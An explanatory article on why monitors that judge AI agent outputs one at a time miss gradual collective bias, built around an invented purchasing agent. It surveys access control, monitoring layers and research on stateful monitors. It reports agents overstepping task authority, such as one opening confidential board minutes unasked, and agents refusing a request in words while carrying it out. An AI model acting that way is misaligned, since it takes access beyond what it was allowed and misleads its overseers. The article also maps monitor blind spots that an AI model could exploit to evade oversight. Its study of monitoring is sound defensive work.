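# Detecting gradual harmful drift in AI agent outputs that pass access controls

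## AI agents, their permissions and the tools that monitor them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases and email. Organisations use access controls to limit what each agent may read, change or send. They also monitor agents with software, much of which predates AI agents. An agent can stay within its permissions on every action and still do harm because its outputs, taken together, favour one supplier, for example, or disadvantage one group of job applicants. A bias that grows slowly is a form of drift, which is a change in an agent's behaviour over time. Whether anyone notices depends on what the monitoring software records and what its makers designed it to detect.

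### How an agent works

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. An agent takes a goal, often a loosely worded one, and acts on it with little supervision. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the parts of such a system: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. (ASD's ACSC is the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, which wrote this guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.)

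*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an AI agent's working cycle. The agent takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. It may go back for more tools and data several times along the way.

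In an agent that helps an office buy printer paper, for example, a program passes each request to a language model. The model replies with a call to search the supplier database, and the program runs the search and returns the rows. The model may then call for delivery records and current prices before it writes a recommendation and calls the email tool to send it. The model produces only text. The program turns some of that text into database queries and emails, and it makes each call under an account whose permissions determine what the call can do.

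ASD's ACSC notes that prompts which look identical can lead to different actions, because models behave partly at random and the surrounding context changes. An agent choosing between two equally good suppliers may therefore have no fixed answer, only a tendency to pick one of them more or less often. Detecting that tendency requires counting its choices over many orders.

### Identity, permission and access control

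A computer system must identify the account behind a request before it can sensibly allow or refuse it. An agent therefore needs an identity, which consists of an account and a credential, such as a cryptographic key or token, showing that the caller may use the account. ASD's ACSC recommends that developers give every agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates and limit its permissions to the minimum its approved tasks require, a principle known as least privilege.

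Booth and colleagues list several existing ways to manage an agent's identity and permissions, including OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that carry specified rights, and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running software a cryptographic identity. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the concept paper's writers, describes people who instead give an agent their own credentials, give it a long-lived key that gives anyone who holds it access to a whole service, or run it on their own machine under their own user account. The agent then acts as the person, and its actions can be recorded under the person's name. Anyone who later wants to count the agent's outputs has to work out which ones were the agent's.

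The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has not yet published the practice guide promised in the concept paper. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) where the paper used "AI".

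A permission is a standing grant that lets an account do something, such as read a particular table. Access control checks requests against these grants. NIST's *access control* glossary entry collects more than a dozen definitions, and one of the plainest is the "decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects". Each check determines whether a particular account may take a particular action on a particular resource. For example, a paper-buying agent may be allowed to read the supplier table and email a certain buyer, but not to change a supplier's bank details. Because each decision concerns one request, approval of the thousandth email usually doesn't depend on what the other 999 contained.

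Access controls can be much finer than that. NIST's blog post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows much narrower grants, and Booth and colleagues are considering an access control standard that lets events trigger policy updates. So a policy could in principle block a supplier's next order once its share of the total passes a set figure. But somebody in purchasing would have to think of that rule and choose the figure. Without it, even a permission that covers a single order will let the agent pick either supplier, since the organisation has approved both.

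A permission does not specify the purpose for which it was given. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. An authorised output is therefore any output or action that the access controls permit, whether or not it serves the permission's purpose.

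### Confidentiality and integrity

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means that nothing leaks, from integrity, which means that nobody wrongly alters data or skews decisions. An agent that sends a secret price list to an outsider breaches confidentiality, while one that overwrites a price in the list breaches integrity. An agent that steers orders towards one of two equal suppliers leaks nothing, and every entry in the order book is true, so the fault lies in the order book as a whole. This counts as a failure of integrity only if the term covers skewed decisions as well as altered data.

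In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussions of computer security dealt with controlling disclosure, and that the US Department of Defense had developed criteria for systems that handle classified information. They argued that the primary concern for business operations and the control of assets was data integrity. Their paper prompted a workshop in Massachusetts that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the outcome as a foundation for further progress in defining a model of information integrity, so specialists were still working out what such a model should contain.

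Commercial pressure later drew attention to leaks as well. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, pointed to the customers, business partners, regulators and shareholders who expect a company to protect its sensitive data, and to the lawsuits that may follow when it fails. A supplier that loses a few hundred orders because an agent slightly favours its competitors is unlikely to know it has anything to complain about. Leaks and break-ins are probably also easier to write rules for, because software can look for signs of them in a single event, such as an outgoing email containing a card number or a login from a machine the account has never used.

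### The monitoring layers

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects content for protected information, such as customer records, and blocks or reports its release. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, crediting NIST, describes the software's purpose as detecting and preventing the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. DLP serves the people responsible for that data. ASD's ACSC now recommends DLP controls tuned to the behaviour of agents.

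Network egress monitoring tracks the destination, volume and timing of traffic leaving an organisation's network, and sometimes its content. Defenders use it to detect stolen data being sent out or an infected machine contacting an attacker's server.

An audit log records who did what, to which resource, when and with what result, but it doesn't raise an alarm on its own. Investigators and auditors use it afterwards to reconstruct events and establish who was responsible, so Booth and colleagues want to link each agent's actions to the agent's own identity.

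A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts by rule. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) describes its purpose as detecting cyber security events and incidents and alerting the security team to investigate. The guidance lists protecting data from theft and from unauthorised access or modification as one of the benefits. This includes protecting data integrity, but the word "unauthorised" excludes changes made by an agent acting within its permissions.

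User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software learns what is normal for a user, account or agent and scores departures from it. Security teams use it to find stolen accounts and dishonest insiders, whose individual actions may all be within their permissions. Of the five layers, it is the most relevant to gradual drift because it compares behaviour at different times.

Security writers have noticed that these tools are poorly suited to agents. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine warns that an agent's calls may carry valid tokens, travel encrypted and go to trusted domains, while the SIEM lacks the context to determine whether the actions are intended or excessive. The article's concern is still a breach. ASD's ACSC goes further and advises operators to monitor agents' outputs and behaviour for indicators of bias and data drift. However, this advice is one item in a long list,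 and ACSC does not specify which tool should do the monitoring or what unbiased outputs would look like.

### The purchasing agent

In an invented example, a purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders a month for an organisation with two approved suppliers, A and B. The suppliers are equally good, and independent buyers handling the same orders would split them evenly. For each order, the agent recommends a supplier in writing to a buyer, who has the authority to place the order and follows the recommendation.

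A's share of the orders starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a month, reaching 62% in month twelve.

| Month | A's share | Orders to A | Orders above an even split | Running total above an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 510 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 53% | 530 | 30 | 60 |
| 6 | 56% | 560 | 60 | 210 |
| 9 | 59% | 590 | 90 | 450 |
| 12 | 62% | 620 | 120 | 780 |

A's monthly excess over an even split grows by 10 orders each month, from 10 to 120, and totals 780 for the year. A therefore receives 6,780 of the 12,000 orders and B receives 5,220, instead of 6,000 each. These counts follow exactly from the example's assumptions, but a real agent's counts would also vary by chance.

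Every recommendation is well written, goes to an authorised buyer and breaks no rule. Read alone, each one makes a reasonable case for a reasonable supplier. But B has lost 780 orders it would otherwise have won, and the organisation now depends on A more than any of its buyers decided it should. The orders show collective bias, a harmful lean across a set of outputs that may not appear in any single output.

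In another procurement scenario, from ASD's ACSC, the agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. Because a trusted identity carried out the actions, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Tighter permissions would have prevented much of this damage, but they would not help with the earlier purchasing agent, which misuses only its ability to choose between A and B and needs that ability to do its job.

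The agent in the example could have come to favour A for several reasons. A new version of the model might prefer the way A describes its products, or the agent's memory of past orders might influence later ones. Someone might also have manipulated the agent deliberately. ASD's ACSC warns that corrupted training data can bias an agent's decisions, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Persuasive text in a supplier's catalogue could plausibly influence an agent's choice of supplier in a similar way.

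Ordinary business measures would be of little help in detecting the drift. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists detecting subtle degradation from model drift and linking an agent's output to business indicators, such as cost savings, among the challenges of monitoring agents. But A and B are equally good, so the purchasing agent's savings are the same in month twelve as in month one.

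## What it means for authorised outputs to be collectively biased

A set of outputs is collectively biased when a measured attribute of the set differs systematically from a stated reference for what unbiased outputs would look like, and the difference harms someone. For the purchasing agent, the set is the year's 12,000 recommendations, the attribute is the supplier it chose, and the reference is the even split that independent buyers would have produced. The agent's recommendations differ from that split by 780 orders, which harms both supplier B and the organisation.

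A short formula expresses the gap. Let xᵢ be 1 if order i went to A and 0 if it went to B, and let rᵢ be the probability that an unbiased buyer would have chosen A for the same order. Then, summing over every order in the set,

G = Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is ½ for every order, so G = 6,780 − 6,000 = 780, or 6.5% of the year's orders. Giving each order its own rᵢ matters when the value differs between orders. For example, if only A could deliver a certain order in time, rᵢ would be 1 for that order, and choosing A would add nothing to the gap.

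The attribute should describe what the agent did. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by agents, tests actions because a model can make different decisions about different groups even when its wording treats them alike. A purchasing agent might praise both suppliers equally but pick A more often. For a recruitment agent, the attribute could be whether it rejects an applicant. For a sales agent that is allowed to email every customer, it could be which customers receive discount offers.

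Some biases are visible only across a group of outputs. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and Licamele, 2026) collects 506 everyday decision scenarios in which language models showed significant implicit bias when given personas of different races, gender identities and political ideologies. One persona's choice of food is little evidence of bias, but when every persona in a group makes the same choice, the model is probably stereotyping. People who took part in the audit prioritised scenarios with such unanimous choices. The personas were simulated, so the atlas does not measure how often working agents harm real people in this way.

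Harm is part of the definition because many regularities are harmless or even useful. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" neutrally for any deviation from a standard. One of their examples is an autonomous weapon with an ethical regulator that stops it firing at enemies near a protected historical site. The regulator makes the weapon's decisions deviate from those of a neutral algorithm, as its designers intended. Collective bias is narrower because it covers only harmful deviations, so somebody has to measure the gap and judge whether it does harm.

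### Why the reference has to come first

Danks and London point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population. Whether either reflects a moral wrong depends on a different standard, for who ought to hold these jobs, and on facts beyond the percentages. Danks and London therefore want anyone who alleges harmful bias to specify the standard.

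The purchasing agent's orders in month twelve, 620 for A and 380 for B, give four different results against four references:

| Reference | A's expected share | Gap in month twelve |
|---|---|---|
| An even split between equal suppliers | 50% | 120 orders too many for A |
| The agent's own record in month eleven | 61% | 10 orders too many for A |
| A contract promising A 62% of orders | 62% | None |
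| A policy of giving A 70% of orders | 70% | 80 orders too few for A |

Much can depend on this choice, as in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), where the government accused a school district near the city of St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, 3.7% of the teachers the district hired were Black. In the surrounding county, 5.7% of teachers were Black, or 15.4% if the city was included, but the city's schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff 50% Black. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that the gap between 3.7% and 5.7% might be small enough to weaken the government's case, while the gap between 3.7% and 15.4% might be large enough to strengthen it. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labour market was relevant. It also rejected the trial court's earlier comparison with the small percentage of Black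 pupils in the district, as a misunderstanding of what the statistics were for.

Researchers who study shopping agents also have to choose what to compare the outputs with. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested which sellers models pick for a product on Amazon. It checked whether the chosen seller had the lowest price, the highest rating, the most reviews, the best feedback or the fastest delivery. It also compared the models' choices with those of the BuyBox, Amazon's proprietary algorithm for designating a default seller, and the two diverged notably. A seller that usually wins the BuyBox could call this a bias. A shopper might prefer the agent's choice, and the researchers see agents as a possible counterweight to algorithms that serve the platform.

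An organisation has to choose a reference before anyone can measure how far the agent's outputs depart from it. The reference can come from a policy, from past records or from what human buyers do with the same orders, and each source has weaknesses.

### Leaks, single errors, chance and bias from the first day

One way to tell collective bias from a leak or a single harmful output is to imagine deleting every output except one. A leaked price list would still be a leak, and an email threatening a supplier would still be harmful. But one of the purchasing agent's recommendations for A would be unobjectionable on its own, because an unbiased buyer might well have made it too.

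Courts have struggled with individual cases for a similar reason. In *Hazelwood*, the government also presented the cases of 55 Black applicants whom the district had turned down. The trial court found intentional discrimination proven in none of them, while the Court of Appeals, applying a different test, found discrimination in 16.

Chance produces gaps too. If an agent with no preference chose between A and B as if by tossing a coin, more than half of all months would miss an even split by ten orders or more. So in a real agent, month one's excess of ten orders would be very weak evidence of anything. The word "systematically" in the definition excludes such gaps. This follows Kelly (2022), who argues in *Bias* that objectionable biases involve systematic departures from a norm or standard of correctness. On this account, a basketball referee who penalises attackers and defenders at random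 in a certain type of collision is incompetent but not biased.

The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some systematic errors are not biases either. Its example is a referee who always penalises the attacker when the defender is at fault, and does so equally to both teams. On Kelly's account this referee is biased, but the reviewer considers him merely bad at his job. Naming the attribute on which bias is measured removes much of the disagreement. His calls show no gap between the two teams but a large one between attackers and defenders. Whether that gap matters depends on what attackers lose by it.

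Bias and drift can also occur separately. An agent that gave A 62% of the orders from its first day would not drift, but A would receive 1,440 more orders in a year than under an even split, nearly twice the excess in the running example. An agent that started at 62% and fell to 50% would drift while becoming less biased. Someone who compares each agent only with its own past will miss the first agent's bias and may raise an alarm about the second agent.

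### Permission and purpose

The purchasing agent has permission to recommend supplier A for any order, but the organisation gave it that permission so that it would choose suppliers on their merits. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overstep the purpose of a task when the software lets them. "Drift" there means overreach within a single task, whereas the purchasing agent drifts from month to month.

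In one task, a user asks for a summary of the third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report, emails the summary and stops. Another sees a mention of a board meeting about marketing budgets, opens the confidential board minutes and adds next quarter's budget plans to its email. No attacker told it to do this, and the tool worked when the agent called it.

Cao and colleagues define an agent's authorisation boundary by the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may stay active. An agent drifts if at least one of its actions crosses this boundary while it pursues the user's goal, without an attacker's influence. Professional norms and explicit policy both set the boundary, so an agent can cross it without breaking a written rule. One type of violation is using data or tools for a purpose incompatible with the original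 task, an idea the researchers took from European data protection law.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven domains. Each task offers a way to do the job within the boundary and a tempting shortcut outside it. A program counts a run as drifting if any tool call matches an entry in a list of violations written for that task, and a language model judges whether the agent finished the job. The results cover 13 models and 25,207 runs. The most capable models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, succeeded in at least 90% of their runs and drifted in 43% to 61% of them. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of its runs, but it succeeded in just 27%, and an agent that does little has few chances to go outside the boundary.

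Most of this overreach was avoidable. Eight of the models attempted each task up to four times, and in 86.18% of the 644 tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without drift. On just 35 tasks, the models drifted in every successful run. But on the average task, only about a third of runs succeeded without drift.

These figures do not show how often agents overreach in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues built the benchmark as a stress test, placed temptations in the tools' replies, and sent tasks back for revision if fewer than two of eight trial runs drifted. Some of the tasks also have defects. One person audited 20 of them and found that 14 had a feasible compliant path, 14 had valid success criteria, and only 12 passed all five checks. An agent bears little blame for drifting on a task it could not complete otherwise, so the exact rates should be treated with caution. However, models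 completed only a small number of tasks solely by drifting, which suggests that this problem affects a minority.

Drift in the benchmark consists of identifiable actions, such as the call that opened the board minutes, which an engineer can write a rule to block. Collective bias may involve no such action. The benchmark scores an action 1 if it crosses the boundary and 0 if it does not, so every one of the purchasing agent's 12,000 recommendations would score 0, and B would still have lost 780 orders.

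Security researchers have described attacks with a similar structure. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that authorised actions can combine to do harm that none of them does alone, and that some threats never take the form of a distinct event. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested threats that build up over many sessions. Cao and colleagues' benchmark does not test them either, because each of its tasks takes place in one session.

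### Hard cases

Suppose B's deliveries really had become less reliable. Independent buyers would also have moved some orders to A, so the reference would rise. If they would have given A 62% of the orders in month twelve, there would be no gap that month, and if they would have given A 55%, the gap would be 70 orders instead of 120. A decline that began only in month nine, however, could not justify the 360 orders above an even split that A had already received by the end of month eight.

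A better sales pitch from A, by contrast, would leave the reference at 50%, because buyers who judged the suppliers by price and delivery would still have no reason to abandon an even split. But it could win orders from AI agents. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI seller rewrote product descriptions using competitors' sales data, and the products' market share among AI shoppers rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points. If A gained orders this way, the purchasing agent could cite A's description as a reason for each choice.

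Management might instead have quietly decided to favour A, perhaps in return for a discount. If the managers had the authority to do this, their decision changes the reference from the day it takes effect. An analyst who didn't know about it would report a bias that the organisation had chosen. If nobody told the agent either, its move towards A would match the new policy only by coincidence and could go well beyond it.

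The decision in *Hazelwood* depended partly on a change of this kind. The federal ban on employment discrimination did not cover public employers until March 1972, and the district's existing staff reflected years of hiring before then. The Supreme Court faulted the Court of Appeals for disregarding figures on the teachers hired after that date. A purchasing total that mixes orders from before and after a policy change can mislead in the same way.

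But a new policy may not settle the question. If the organisation had promised to treat its approved suppliers equally, the same orders could follow the policy and still break the promise. Danks and London describe similar conflicts, in which a system can satisfy a legal standard only by deviating from a statistical one, or the reverse. An analyst can measure how far the orders deviate from each standard, but the organisation has to decide which standard should take priority.

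Opposite biases can cancel out in the total. Suppliers A and B would each receive 500 orders in a month if the agent gave A 70% of 500 large orders and 30% of 500 small ones, so the overall gap would be zero. Compared with an even split, however, B would lose 100 large orders and gain 100 small ones, so it would earn less. The bias appears if the analyst examines large orders separately or compares the value of the orders instead of their number.

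The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a total of this sort. Connecticut required employees to pass a written examination before they could become permanent supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. Black employees who had failed sued. The state later promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, and argued that this final result defeated the employees' claim. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because the law protected each employee's opportunity to compete, and promoting other Black candidates did not remedy the harm to those who sued.

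Federal guidelines cited in the case treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The pass rate for Black candidates was about 68% of the rate for white candidates. The guidelines were written for employment, but an analyst could apply the same rule to the purchasing agent by analogy. The monthly total would meet the 80% threshold because each supplier wins half the orders. Among the large orders, B's success rate would be 43% of A's, which is well below it.

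If an analyst divides 1,000 orders by size, department, delivery address and day of the week, some group will probably look lopsided by chance. It is safer to choose the groups in advance, according to who could be harmed.

In the last case, A's share stays at 50% while the agent's reasons change. At first the agent compares delivery dates with each order's deadline. After a model update it mostly picks whichever supplier comes first in the search results, and the database happens to put each supplier first half the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found a similar change when Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. The model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of a page to favouring those in the top row. Market shares also shifted substantially, so totals may not stay even when an agent's reasons change. *A Cue's Hidden Price*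 (2026) cites another experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts caused large and predictable shifts in what agents chose.

A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes. Someone who draws conclusions about the United States from a single city uses a biased process, but the outcome is unbiased if the city happens to be representative of the country. Similarly, the purchasing agent's new habit heavily skews its orders towards whichever supplier comes first in the results, but the orders are not collectively biased between A and B, because neither supplier has lost anything. The habit could soon start to do harm, however. If the agent picks the first supplier 90% of the time and the database begins to put A first for 65% of orders, A's share will rise to 62% without any further change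 in the agent.

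## Why checking outputs one at a time is not enough

Software that monitors AI systems usually judges one exchange at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this caused for Anthropic when it let its Claude models operate computers. When a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, the click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

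The purchasing agent's recommendations raise the same difficulty. The argument that a check on single outputs will miss their bias runs as follows:

1. The check receives one output and its immediate context, such as the order and the suppliers' current prices.
2. Every output in the biased set could also have come from an unbiased agent.
3. So a check that passes everything an unbiased agent might produce also passes everything in the biased set.

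Suppose that in month twelve the agent recommends supplier A for 620 of 1,000 orders and supplier B for the other 380. An unbiased buyer would have chosen A for any one of these orders half the time, so a check that rejected a single recommendation for either supplier would also reject good work. A check that looks at one recommendation at a time therefore passes all 1,000, just as it would have passed 500 for each supplier.

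The argument doesn't apply to a check that stores earlier outputs, or to one whose context includes totals. If the order form displays each supplier's share for the year, even a check with no memory can compare that share with a limit. The argument also fails when the biased agent does something an unbiased one would not. If only B can deliver an order in time, recommending A is a mistake, and a check that has the delivery dates can catch it.

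In month twelve, the biased agent recommends A 62% of the time and the unbiased agent 50% of the time, so each recommendation for A is slight evidence of bias. A check on single outputs can act on this evidence only by flagging recommendations for A. It would then flag half of the unbiased agent's orders, and nobody would keep a check that rejects that many good orders. The evidence becomes useful when somebody adds it up over many orders.

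Real checks also raise false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2% of recommendations for A and 1% of those for B, perhaps because A's product descriptions are longer. It would raise 15 false alarms a month if recommendations were split evenly, and about 16 in month twelve. A reviewer could notice that increase only by counting alarms across many outputs.

### Requirements on one run and on many

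Computer scientists have a precise version of this distinction. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the protections in an operating system. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if it can judge each run of the program separately, and only if every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. In symbols, a policy P on a set of runs Π must have the form

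P(Π) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π

where p is a test of a single run. Access control has this form, because a run breaks the policy as soon as an account attempts an operation it has no right to perform.

Suppose an agent assigns ten purchasing orders to supplier A or B, handling each order in a separate run. A monitor can enforce "never recommend a supplier that cannot deliver by the deadline" by checking each order without any information about the other nine. It can't enforce "give neither supplier more than six of the ten orders" this way. If the agent gives A seven orders, it has broken the rule, but any one of those seven would have been fine if one of the other six had gone to B.

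In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. One of their examples is a service contract that requires an average response time below one second over all runs together. An inspector can't judge a slow run by itself under this contract, because enough quick runs could make up for it. If the contract instead required that average within each run, the inspector could judge every run separately.

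Another of their examples is closer to the purchasing agent. A program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program satisfies this policy because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. A second program violates the policy by always outputting the secret. Each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program, so a monitor that passes every run of the first will pass every run of the second. Similarly, an unbiased buyer might have made any one of the biased agent's recommendations.

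Rules about long-run averages have another problem, which is that no finite set of observations can show that one has been permanently broken. After the first year, the purchasing agent's gap of 780 orders would vanish if it sent the next 1,560 orders to B. An organisation can avoid this by setting a limit for a fixed period, for instance by allowing A at most 550 of each month's 1,000 orders. Once A has received 551 in a month, later orders can't undo the breach. Schneider's paper treats availability similarly. A monitor can't enforce a rule that every user eventually gets access to a resource, but it can enforce a maximum waiting time.

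A monitor can enforce a monthly limit by keeping a count if a run is a whole month's work instead of one order. So the theory shows only that monitors can't detect collective bias while they treat every order separately. Adding more checks on single orders doesn't help, because monitors used together enforce only the combination of their separate policies, as Schneider notes. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the algorithms researchers have since developed for monitoring requirements that apply to several runs at once.

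### SafetyDrift: safe steps in an unsafe sequence

Harm can also build up within a single run. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, define safety drift as a sequence of actions that are each safe in their immediate context but that together violate a safety requirement. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails containing personal details, saves the data to a working file and sends out a summary with the raw data still in it. (The term is not settled. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that refuse a malicious request in words and then begin to carry it out.)

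Their monitor tracks three things during a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, an agent that has read sensitive data and made an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, is rated "violated" and stays at that level because the request can't be undone.

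Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step. They used these frequencies in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. If P is the table of one-step probabilities, the matrix power Pʰ gives the probability of reaching "violated" within h steps. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of violating on the next step and a 46% chance within five. The monitor uses a separate table for each category of task and raises an alarm when the probability of a violation passes a threshold.

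The data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, each repeated several times. Of the 72 runs held back for testing, 38 ended in a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules applied to each step | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same model, also shown the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
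| Markov chain monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The Markov monitor warned 3.7 steps ahead on average, but the comparison with the language models favours it because the rules that labelled 85% of the steps also supply its inputs. The language models had to infer the labels those rules would assign. The rules also can't check an email's contents, so a run could count as a violation even if the agent had removed the personal details before sending.

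The task's category also largely predicts whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in one, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every run in those two categories, without looking at any steps, would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raising false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

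The same pattern appears in *SciTrace* (2026). In one biology task, an agent queried a database of pathogen genomes, searched for antibiotic-resistance genes and asked for a protein structure prediction. A monitor that judged each tool call separately approved all three, but a check on the whole sequence blocked the third. The sequence check caught 78.8% of the tasks in which the call-by-call monitor approved everything but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe.

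These results apply only partly to the purchasing agent. The SafetyDrift runs had between 2 and 25 steps, averaging about 8. At that average, a year of purchasing would take roughly 100,000 steps across 12,000 separate runs, and a monitor that restarted with each order would find nothing wrong in any of them. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 multi-turn sequences, marks the turn at which the first sign of risk appears and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm, but nobody could identify such turns in the purchasing agent's year.

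### A monitor can keep a count

The obvious reply is to give the monitor a memory. Schneider's paper includes a very simple one, a monitor that remembers whether the program has read a file and, if it has, refuses to let it send any messages. Counting suppliers takes little more. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, study sequences of yes-or-no outcomes and describe a monitor that stores the share of "yes" outcomes so far, R, and updates it after each one. If xₜ is 1 when order t goes to A and 0 otherwise, then

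Rₜ = (xₜ + (t − 1)Rₜ₋₁) / t

R is exactly A's share of the orders to date, however the agent has behaved. This objection refutes any claim that monitoring software is inherently unable to detect collective bias.

But the count works only if the monitor receives the attribute. If its records show only that the agent emailed an authorised buyer, a recommendation for A looks the same as one for B. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that when everything a monitor observes has the same probability distribution in clean and unsafe episodes, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Storing and reprocessing the same transcript doesn't help, because the monitor needs evidence from outside it. For the purchasing agent, that evidence is the supplier's name, which is in the order book.

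The monitor also needs a reference to compare the count against, such as an even split or a share promised by contract, and memory alone cannot establish which one applies.

Even with both in place, R can mislead. At the end of the year it is 56.5%, although the agent is by then giving A 62% of the orders, because R includes earlier months when A's share was lower. Counting each month separately gives a more current figure, but fewer orders make a small gap harder to tell from chance. To estimate the agent's present tendency from its past choices, the analyst must also make an assumption about how that tendency changes. Cano and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a process that keeps flipping one coin for a long stretch before switching to the other. A monitor designed for a single unchanging coin would report a strong bias,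 even though heads and tails even out in the long run.

The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) update an estimate of bias after every decision, with statistical guarantees on its accuracy. Those guarantees apply only when the system has settled into a stable pattern, which a drifting agent has not.

### A strong bias may show in single outputs

Checking outputs one at a time can catch a bias strong enough to make the agent recommend supplier A for orders that only B can deliver in time. These mistakes are detectable because A is the wrong choice for those orders, regardless of how often the agent picks it. In the running example, the suppliers are equally good for every order, so the agent could send all 1,000 orders to A and each recommendation would still look reasonable.

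An agent may also state an improper reason. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by giving them pairs of applications that differed in one detail. The models openly discussed many of the details that changed their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and a reviewer could notice such a remark in a single output. (It would not prove much, since Grok sometimes raised an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant.)

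Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion than for otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where that detail changed the decision, and the researchers used 2,500 applications to establish the effect. So a reviewer reading outputs one at a time can expect to catch a bias that causes obvious errors or that the model mentions, but will probably miss one that only changes close decisions.

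### A better reviewer would notice

The SafetyDrift experiment used Claude Haiku, a small language model, to judge steps, and the model raised false alarms more often when shown more of the run. Newer models are much better at this sort of work. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given full transcripts, identified the exact group of messages that researchers had planted in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it agreed to assess. All of these conversations were harmful, so the figures measure how well the models find the cause of a harm, not whether they would have noticed the harm unprompted.

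The models also had the whole transcript. Even a perfect reader of one recommendation for A learns only that the agent chose A and what reasons it gave. The same is true of a person who reviews each outgoing message separately. A capable reviewer with the whole month's orders could well notice the imbalance, but would do so by comparing the orders. This objection is therefore a reason to show good reviewers more of the record, and it does not support checking outputs one at a time.

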